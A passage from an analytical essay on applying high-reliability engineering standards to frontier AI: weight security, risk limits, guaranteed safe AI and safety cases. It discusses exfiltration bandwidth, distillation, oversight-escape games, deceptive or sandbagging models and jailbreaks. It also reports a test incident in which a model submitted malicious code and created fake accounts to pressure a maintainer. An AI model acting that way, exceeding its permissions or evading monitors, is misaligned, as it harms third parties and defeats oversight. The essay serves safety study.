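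One field can also have strict standards while a closely related one has lax ones. In 2007 GAO investigators used a bogus company to obtain a licence to buy radioactive material. The regulator had printed the licence on ordinary paper, so they altered the permitted quantity and ordered dozens of industrial gauges containing material that could have been used in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

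Sometimes every part works but the specification is wrong. Leveson describes a Navy pilot who, following instructions for a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired what should have been a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way. The designers had written the software to switch to a better-placed missile in such cases, so it met its requirements when it fired a live one.

Failures inside the stated conditions are harder to find. In one case, chip fragments survived in tests of a nuclear control device. Warheads have no such failures on record, and neither does seL4's verified code, according to its developers.

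This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because a guarantee that assumes everyone follows the rules can never fail through human error. The formula from Ord and colleagues also applies here, with *A* now meaning that the conditions hold. Suppose a lock fails once in a million attempts if crews do not know the code, that there is one chance in 100 that they do know it, and that an attempt then succeeds one time in ten. The overall chance of failure is

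10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or one in 1,000. Replacing the lock with one that fails once in a billion attempts would make almost no difference, while halving the chance that crews know the code would halve the risk.

Some failures are also much more likely than others to become public. Nobody could hide an accidental nuclear explosion, and anyone can examine seL4's code. But a state that broke a cipher or got past a guard within its stated conditions would keep quiet and continue reading the messages. Arrests and news reports do reveal spies and leaks, so the record for keys and guards probably overstates the share of failures that people caused.

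## Guarding the weights of frontier models against states

The part of AI that most resembles the classified fields is protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A company may take years and spend a fortune finding these numbers, but anyone who copies the file has the model. Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out that a person with the weights can also remove most of the safeguards. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can't control a copy on someone else's computers.

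### Weights compared with keys

As with a cryptographic key, a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, and the owner may never notice. Counting the files would not reveal the theft because the originals would still be there, just as counting key lists did not expose John Walker, who copied them for the Soviet Union.

Stolen weights are harder to deal with than stolen encryption keys. A network manager can replace a stolen key and protect all later messages, but training a new model doesn't disable the stolen one. However, a stolen model loses much of its value once better ones appear, while an old key can decrypt recorded messages for decades.

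The large size of the weights file helps the defender. A covert channel that leaks one bit per second can leak a cryptographic key in minutes, but would need 500,000 years to leak a two-terabyte model. If a data centre sent customers a million tokens (word fragments) per second, at four bytes each, and a thief disguised the weights as 1% of that traffic, the theft would take 19 months. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut that to five months, with some loss of quality. But over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, the whole uncompressed file could be copied in four and a half hours.

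Frontier model weights are easier to steal because they are in constant use. A cipher machine can keep its key sealed inside, but companies load a model's weights onto large numbers of chips that answer customers around the clock, and researchers need to study and alter them. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of an effort to write stricter standards said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, but expected companies to confine them to data centres.

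### RAND's five levels

Most companies and researchers who discuss weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND. The scale groups attackers by their resources and defines a security level for each group.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
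| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

For the highest security level, Nevo and colleagues called for physical limits on how much data can leave any network that holds weights, and for hardware that runs a model without ever releasing its weights. Researchers who need closer access to the weights would work on completely isolated networks.

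According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of an Anthropic announcement, RAND considered robust protection against states "currently not possible" and thought it would require help from the national security community.

SL5 assumes an extremely capable adversary, but it falls short of a near-worst-case guarantee. The people now turning it into a standard define it as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations, and they attach no probability to that. If a defence had an 85% chance of withstanding such an operation for two years, and each two-year period were independent, its chance of lasting a decade would be 0.85⁵, or about 44%. Such a defence might be good enough for weights that will be obsolete in two years, but no one would accept it for a warhead.

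### Building the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. About 100 people contribute to its technical work, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls, built on NIST's catalogue of safeguards. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies cannot add these quickly in an emergency and so have to plan them years ahead. It also identifies places where private companies may need the government's help.

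A related draft, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, adapts the Pentagon's rules for cloud companies that handle secret data, changing some controls and adding new ones. The *Securing AI from exfiltration* essay lists another group, Intelligence Security Lab, that is developing highly secure computing clusters.

Estimates of the time and cost of reaching SL5 are rough. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and "massive investment". It also argued that government involvement was probably necessary, since a company would bear the cost while much of the benefit went to everyone else. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

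Even perfect protection of the weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques that make models better, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. These techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent.

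### What the companies promise

Anthropic has published the most detail about how it protects its weights. In its February 2026 risk report, the company says it protects the weights of its more dangerous models against most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, allows only approved software on employees' devices, and requires a second employee to approve each request for access to weights. Anthropic had listed this kind of approval, called multi-party authorization, among its planned safeguards in October 2024.

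Requiring a second employee's approval is weaker than the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which requires both people to watch each other throughout the task. Someone who approves a request may not see what the requester then does. OpenAI described a similar control in 2024, saying that staff needed approval from several people to access storage holding sensitive research weights.

Anthropic's security claim explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Walker would have counted as one. The controls may still stop such a person, but Anthropic does not claim that they will.

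Until May 2025, the exclusion of insiders covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened it that month, when it first put this level of protection into effect (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In its changelog, Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at the time was many people getting help with biological or chemical weapons, and that a trick that defeats a model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. This argument is reasonable for amateurs seeking weapons, but it does not address an employee who sells the model to a foreign government.

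Anthropic also gave up a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

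The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security close to SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the latter, it says developers should be able to argue that stealing the weights would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. They should also guard against their own employees, including the chief executive. SL4 seems too low to support the argument about state-backed teams, because RAND designed it to resist states' routine operations, not their top-priority ones.

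Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own, but it promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, in which case the delay lasts until it can make a strong safety argument. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. The policy requires outside review of some risk reports, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision in most cases.

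Anthropic's concrete security plans are in a separate roadmap of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One project was to try out its main work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the company moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September 2026 because it prioritized more general improvements. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

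By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was measuring how much they slowed its work, though it had put little effort into the physical controls. It now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". Its target for broader hardening is July 2027, but it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of that year. The capability that would call for near-SL4 security could therefore arrive before the hardening is in place.

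Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. According to an analysis of the April update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. That is still well short of a standard for stopping states. Google DeepMind may also accept a lower level if that level matches the security of similar models elsewhere, or if the company judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

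The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires adequate security controls for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The framework is included in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

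All three companies therefore let their rivals' behaviour affect how much protection they promise. The Pentagon's limit on accidental detonation does not depend on how safe other countries' warheads are. The companies' reasoning makes more sense when several equally capable models are already easy to steal, since securing one more does little to keep the capability from a hostile state. It is weaker when one company is well ahead, because that company's security determines whether a state can get the best model.

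### Whether classified-grade protection is worth the cost

Supporters of stricter security expect frontier models to become military assets. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the most advanced systems need protection in proportion to the danger to national security, and that most companies remain vulnerable to capable states and criminals. Nevo adds that AI will make weaker attackers more capable. If a criminal group can use AI to do the work of 100 specialists, a company that planned only for criminals will face an attacker close to RAND's fourth grade.

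Critics answer that isolation would slow research, which could lose a company its lead just as theft could. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a foreign rival, theft would wipe out that lead, and strict isolation would prevent theft but slow research by 20%. Isolation would then set the company back 2.4 months a year. That is worthwhile if the yearly chance of theft is 50%, which makes the expected loss from theft three months, but not if the chance is 10%, which makes it only 0.6 months. This calculation leaves out any harm the thief might do with the model, which could easily outweigh the delay, and no one outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of the chance of theft.

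The SL5 Task Force hopes to reduce the delay by designing controls around how AI companies work, instead of copying government practice unchanged. Anthropic's prototypes should show how large the delay is, at least for one company. A rule that applied to every developer would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage, except against developers in countries that refused to adopt it.

Another objection is that developers already publish the weights of models only months behind the best closed ones, so a thief gains little. ekr (2026) also argues in *AI security policy* that trusted developers should offer open-weight models, because users may otherwise turn to malicious ones. But the value of stolen weights depends more on which capabilities the open models lack than on how many months behind they are. If the newest model can automate AI research and the open ones cannot, a few months'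 access could be very valuable to a state. Companies also keep some models for internal use, and these may be further ahead of the open models than anything on sale. Still, once an open model has a dangerous capability, guarding older closed models with the same capability achieves little.

Distillation is harder to guard against because it copies a model's capability without taking the weights. An attacker sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about four gigabytes, one five-hundredth the size of a two-terabyte model, so a limit on outgoing data that would stop the theft of weights could let all the answers through. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat model* therefore lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, along with its weights and the research behind it.

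But distillation, unlike theft, usually produces an imperfect imitation and requires many queries to the model, which the company can look for and block. If the company has never released the model, the copier can't query it without first gaining access inside the company. Strong weight security is therefore most useful for unreleased models, provided that the company also controls who can query them.

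In 2026, Anthropic failed to stop contractors from using its models without authorization. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights, but one of the company's most capable models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, much as the FBI learned of the Navy spy John Walker from his former wife, and cut off access within 90 minutes.

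## Proposals to hold AI behaviour to a proved or quantified standard

Securing a model's weights stops other people from misusing a copy, but it doesn't control how the model behaves when its owner runs it. Some researchers want a strict standard for that behaviour too, and have proposed numerical limits on the chance of catastrophe, like Walske's limits for warheads, and mathematical proofs that an AI system will stay within safe bounds. Engineers with experience of aircraft and nuclear plants want AI companies to make proper use of safety cases, the structured arguments those industries use to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

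### How small a chance of extinction

In the 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used nuclear power to set a safety standard for AI. He reasoned that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown per year, they should accept only a one-in-100-million to one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction. By that standard, he considered current AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

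Those multiples imply a present risk of about 0.1% per year. Some people who build AI have given higher figures. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the yearly risk *p* satisfies

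(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.9

which gives about 1% a year, or one million to ten million times Russell's limit.

Russell's figure for a meltdown is 1,000 times stricter than the American rule. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), the US regulator requires reactor designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Using the American figure, if extinction must still be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, its limit becomes one in 100,000 to one in a million per year. A risk of 0.1% would still be 100 to 1,000 times too high.

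The step from meltdown to extinction is also a judgement, and arguably a lenient one. Russell asks for extinction to be only 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, though it would kill 800,000 times as many people as a meltdown that killed a hypothetical 10,000. Even a standard that gave extinction no special weight would rule out a 0.1% yearly risk of it. Starr's ceiling for nuclear power, 100 deaths a year per million people, allows each person a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of being killed. Because extinction would kill everyone, a 0.1% yearly chance of it exposes each person to ten times that risk.

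Khlaaf and West argue that AI safety frameworks do not adequately answer "How safe is safe enough?" Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. But whether present AI meets such a limit depends much less on the limit than on the estimate of risk. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and other experts consider the risk negligible, a disagreement that setting a limit will not settle.

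### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants companies to replace such judgements with calculations. His model is the work physicists did before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, to assess whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of this at slightly less than one in three million.

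*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. It gives Compton's own figure as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, about 90 times the newspaper's, and calls the story apocryphal. The story is therefore a poor precedent for any particular number, but the demand for a calculation does not depend on it.

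Tegmark told The Guardian that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, their agreement would create the political will for global safety rules.

The paper shows what such a calculation currently involves. Its researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight. In one, a model plays an AI that wants to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates events and decides whether the escape succeeded. The researchers estimated how often an overseer would beat an opponent rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale. The estimates were about 9% for the escape game, 10% and 14% for two others, and 52% for a debate game where guessing wins half the time.

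Failure rates of around 90% in three of the games are similar to Tegmark's figure. But Engels and colleagues caution that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The results may help researchers find forms of oversight that remain effective as the opponent improves. They are not yet evidence about how often a company would lose control of a real system.

A single probability would not be enough, because companies keep building new systems. If every generation carries the same independent chance *p* of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With two generations a year, that chance falls below 50% in under four years if *p* is 10%, and in about 35 years if *p* is 1%.

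Compton's colleagues could work from the known physics of nuclear reactions, but nobody has equations that predict whether an AI will evade its overseers. Trials are not a practical substitute, because by the 3/*n* rule, confirming that the risk of disaster is below one in 100 million per year would take 300 million years without one. A company that announced a tiny probability would mostly be expressing confidence in its own argument, which may be wrong.

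A limit could still put the burden of proof on the developer, as Walske's did for new warheads. But AI developers have no design as easy to analyse as Sandia's, so a limit like Russell's would in practice ban the most advanced systems until someone found such a design. Russell would probably accept that, since he signed a public letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. For the proposal to succeed, a developer would have to show a regulator a calculation that outsiders could check, with a result below a limit fixed in advance. The games are a small first step towards such a calculation.

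### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Russell and Tegmark are also among the 17 authors of the founding statement of a more ambitious approach. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of dangerous systems supply a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of.
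- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of harm, that other people can audit. It shows that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The acceptable level of risk should ideally come from collective deliberation.

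The paper's case against relying on tests resembles Sandia's. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's underlying technology for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Someone could also plant a trigger that is practically impossible to find in a model without already knowing it. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. A test result holds only if later conditions resemble those of the test, and a powerful AI may change those conditions. The paper compares the present state of AI with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

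A narrow example shows how the three parts fit together. Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never be hotter than 100 °C. Each minute it chooses an amount of heat *u*, enough to warm the tank by 0 to 5 degrees. A pump cools the tank by 3 degrees a minute. Everything else, such as the weather and the reaction in the tank, changes the temperature by an amount *w*, which engineers have found never exceeds 2 degrees either way. If the temperature is now *T*, the world model gives the temperature a minute later as

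*T*′ = *T* + *u* − 3 + *w*

The specification is that *T* must be at most 100 at every reading. In the worst case *w* is 2, so *T*′ is *T* + *u* − 1, and the tank stays within the limit if

*u* ≤ 101 − *T*

A short program between the AI and the heater can enforce this rule. At 98 degrees, the program lets the AI raise the temperature by up to 3 degrees. If the AI tries to raise it by 5, the program switches the heater off.

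The proof uses an invariant, as the seL4 proof does. If the tank is at or below 100 degrees now, switching the heater off satisfies the rule, so a safe choice exists. Any choice that satisfies the rule leaves the tank at or below 100 a minute later, when the same reasoning applies. A tank that starts within the limit therefore stays within it. The proof does not depend on how the AI works or whether it is trying to overheat the tank.

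The guarantee no longer holds if the pump fails, because the tank can then warm by 2 degrees a minute even with the heater off, which the model did not allow for. Engineers could add the pump to the model. If it breaks down with a probability of one in a million per hour, and nothing else cools the tank, the verifier can no longer prove that the tank never overheats, only that the chance of overheating in a year is at most 8,760 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.9%. To lower that bound, the owner would have to buy a second pump or a more reliable one, since a better AI would make no difference.

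### Whether the method works beyond the tank

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a complete model of the physical world to connect the symbols to. To prove that an AI will not help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, researchers would need to predict what the virus does in a human body, which is far beyond present biology. Dickson also found that engineers have verified programs and chips under simplifying assumptions, but have rarely proved anything as broad as advocates of guaranteed safe AI hope to prove.

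Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to its critics in 2025. She argued that a model need not be complete as long as it is a sound *over-approximation*, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen, even if it also includes things that cannot. She added that developers can start with narrow uses, where such models are feasible.

An over-approximation is useful only if it is tight enough to leave a safe action that is also worth taking. In the tank example, suppose the weather and the reaction never change the temperature by more than 1.2 degrees. A model that allows for 2 degrees is still sound, and the owner loses only a little heating. A model that allows for 3 degrees also works, since turning the heater off still keeps the tank from warming. But if the engineers know so little that they must allow for 4 degrees, the tank might warm even with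 the heater off, and no program can guarantee that it stays within the limit.

Controllers for pumps, power grids and industrial plants could plausibly meet that condition. Meeting it would be much harder for a general chatbot, because people can do almost anything with an answer about virology. A sound model would have to include the harmful uses, and the verifier would then block nearly every answer on the subject, leaving the chatbot safe but of little use to a doctor. Dickson's objection is strongest for these general systems, which are also the ones that prompted the proposal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has raised the separate problem of specifying what such an AI should do.

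The seL4 helicopter trials have some value as a precedent, but the proof covered the kernel, not the helicopter's flight. Even for the tank, the claim that *w* never exceeds 2 degrees comes from measurement and engineering judgement, and a proof checker cannot test it.

### How ARIA's programme changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, funded the idea and chose David Dalrymple to lead the work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", roughly the role of the program between the AI and the heater. ARIA (2024) divided the programme into three technical areas, and its chief executive at the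 time said a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety".

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled one of the three, which would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the modelling and proving. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general models would soon have many of the skills needed anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would get the money.

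Ammann, by then the programme's director, reported in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that £18 million had moved from this work to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose signals once had their own wires but now travel over the internet.

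One change followed from faster progress in AI and the other from politics. Neither was a response to a failed attempt to prove an AI's behaviour safe. The original gatekeeper would have checked what an AI does, but the revised plan mainly applies proofs to products that AI helps to make, such as a verified firewall. That firewall could protect a power station from an AI-assisted attack without restraining the attacking AI. The revised plan keeps the original aim for some machines, including systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour engineers can certify.

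Ammann counts the programme a success, in the narrow sense, if it produces convincing demonstrations on systems that matter and the tools that make them possible. It has until the end of 2027 to do so. The larger hope is that others will then use the tools more widely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one team has interviewed more than 80 specialists in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains work, and is working with companies on products. This work could be valuable, but it does not come close to providing a guarantee about a frontier model. The plan also acknowledges that how much AI can help with the proving depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

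### Trusting the system around the AI

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who helped to develop safety cases for critical software, think that proof addresses the part of safety engineering that already works best. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) divides the traditional process into eight steps and finds only three of them in guaranteed safe AI: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. They want explicit attention to three other steps, which they consider the most important and the most prone to failure. These are searching for hazards, checking that the requirements deal with every hazard, and assembling the whole argument for safety.

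Experience in aviation supports them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its makers failed to verify that a system met its requirements; the faults were in the requirements themselves. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could mislead the flight-control software. The corresponding mistake in the tank example would be to leave the pump out of the model, which even a flawless proof would not reveal.

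A second paper by Bloomfield and Rushby, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), argues for "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". It says that because nobody fully understands how a trained model works, engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and have something else check its actions as it runs. The paper calls this checker a guard, though it monitors an AI rather than the traffic between two networks. A guard can be much simpler than the system it monitors. For example, operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by monitoring a few pressures, temperatures and flows, without tracking everything in the core. AI companies instead try to fix a dangerous model by adjusting the model itself, which the paper compares to a fox guarding a henhouse.

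They also prefer designs that make a failure impossible over designs that make it improbable. A civil reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, which is a stronger argument than any calculation that an explosion is unlikely. When engineers need to quantify a risk, they should give both the failure rate and their confidence in it. Developers cannot reach the failure rates aviation demands by doing ordinary testing more diligently.

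A guard is most convincing where checking an action is easier than choosing it. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this is often untrue of general AI agents that write programs, do research or answer letters. It is hard to define a correct result for such work, and the guard will probably need AI of its own. The guard and the agent may then share a weakness, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn engineers not to assume that the two will fail independently.

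The number of failures also depends on the amount of use. Suppose a company handles a billion requests a day, one in 10,000 is for something dangerous, and a guard wrongly passes one in a million of those. The guard receives 100,000 dangerous requests a day and lets one through about every ten days. The safeguards on US nuclear weapons, by contrast, have faced only 32 serious accidents in all.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not offer their method as a way to prevent human extinction. They regard the focus on existential risk as a distraction, partly because they thought in 2025 that current technology was a long way from real intelligence. That judgement has held up poorly, and ARIA was already reorganising a programme that autumn because models were improving faster than expected. Their other complaint, which has held up better, is that a threat that could end humanity calls for massive assurance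 even if its probability is low, but they saw regulators paying attention instead to trivial tests and to protections inside the models.

### Safety cases written after the fact

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to "safety cases" in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper from the University of York, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the term but not most of the method. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers there and elsewhere maintain a safety case from the start of a system's design until its retirement. Work on AI safety cases mostly begins once a model exists and focuses on whether it is safe to release.

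The York paper compares this with aircraft engines. Engineers consider an engine safe both because they can show how their decisions throughout its design reduced the danger and because tests confirm those decisions. The equivalent for AI would cover choices made before and during training, such as whether to remove material about biological weapons from the training data or adopt a design that performs better but hides more of its reasoning.

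Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but omits the reasoning that should connect the evidence to the claim. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, because the test was badly designed or because it held back, and a proper case would have to explain why lack of skill is the right explanation. Without such reasoning, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

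AI researchers can partly defend their reliance on late evidence. Developers often discover a model's abilities only by testing it after training, whereas a jet engine's designers know roughly what it will do before they build it, so some of this reliance is unavoidable. The York paper accepts that these tests are rigorous and could form an important part of a fuller case. Its stronger argument is that researchers justify safety cases for AI by citing the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, but that record does not support a method that leaves out what those industries do.

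Safety engineers disagree about how to keep a safety case from being one-sided. Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. But Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something similar, with explicit counter-cases and a record of every doubt the developers have answered or knowingly accepted.

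So far, safety cases for frontier AI are mainly sketches and templates, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute. The York paper adds an illustrative case about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. A successful case would follow one model from the first design decisions onwards and persuade a sceptical reader with the power to stop its release. Nuclear regulators have that kind of power, but Anthropic usually makes the final decision about its own models.

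## How far frontier AI shares these features

Frontier AI has, or may soon have, most of the features that justify a near-worst-case guarantee, but hardly any of those that make one achievable. The table covers how the models behave. Protecting their weights is a separate problem, more like protecting cryptographic keys.

| Feature | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| *Justifies strictness* | |
| Catastrophic, irreversible failure | None so far, disputed for future models |
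| Failure may go unnoticed | Yes |
| State attacker, or one success is enough | Yes for misuse, disputed for the model itself |
| Victims beyond compensation | Yes, if the failure is catastrophic |
| *Makes it attainable* | |
| Small, written-down function | No |
| Safe state | Yes, while people can still switch it off |
| Mechanism understood | Only in small part |
| Slow change | No |
| Vetted users | Only for restricted versions |
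| One authority pays and can refuse | No |

### Whether a failure can be undone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on AI alignment, argues that humanity has to succeed on its first attempt to align an AI capable of overpowering everyone. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if that AI has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct them and try again.

Steven Byrnes makes a similar argument in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as broadly capable as a person). Some of Byrnes's former colleagues built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it against heat and radiation on the ground, but it had to work the first time it reached the sun, and it did. Byrnes thinks developers will face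 the same situation when AIs first spread around the world and get a chance to make their power permanent.

Others expect AI to improve gradually, so that small failures expose its flaws while people can still fix them. An incident in July 2026 supports this view. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Staff had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

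UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of the paused tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control of AI should centre on this kind of practice, with staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorization, though it still considers tests before release necessary.

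Some of Yudkowsky's critics argue that an AI's first attempt to seize power would also have to succeed, because a failed attempt would alarm everybody. This is reassuring if AIs are likely to try too early, but a capable AI might wait.

Byrnes replies that gradual progress doesn't help if the dangerous situation differs too much from the earlier ones. If someone fears that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the yield, then one with two tenths, gives no protection. The analogy fits dangers that show no warning signs below some threshold. AI has produced warning signs, including the fake accounts, so the disagreement is about whether developers can learn from small failures how to prevent a very large one, and whether they will have time.

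Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, and each cycle of release, failure and repair halves that chance. The chance is about 0.3% after five cycles, but it doesn't fall below one in a million until the 17th. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. At that pace, 17 cycles would take more than three years, even if no new model introduced another flaw.

Many of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have never used AI, and nobody could compensate them. Even the July incident affected people who were not involved in the test.

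### Whether there is an attacker

People attack AI models, and Byrnes points out that despite years of work, nobody has built a language model that users cannot "jailbreak", or trick into breaking its rules. There is a good case for demanding strict guarantees when one jailbreak would be enough to help someone make a biological weapon. It is less clear whether developers should treat the model itself as an opponent.

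Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that developers should not demand near-worst-case guarantees while training an AI. In his view, a computer defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will focus on the ones that get through. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, does not search for ways around it.

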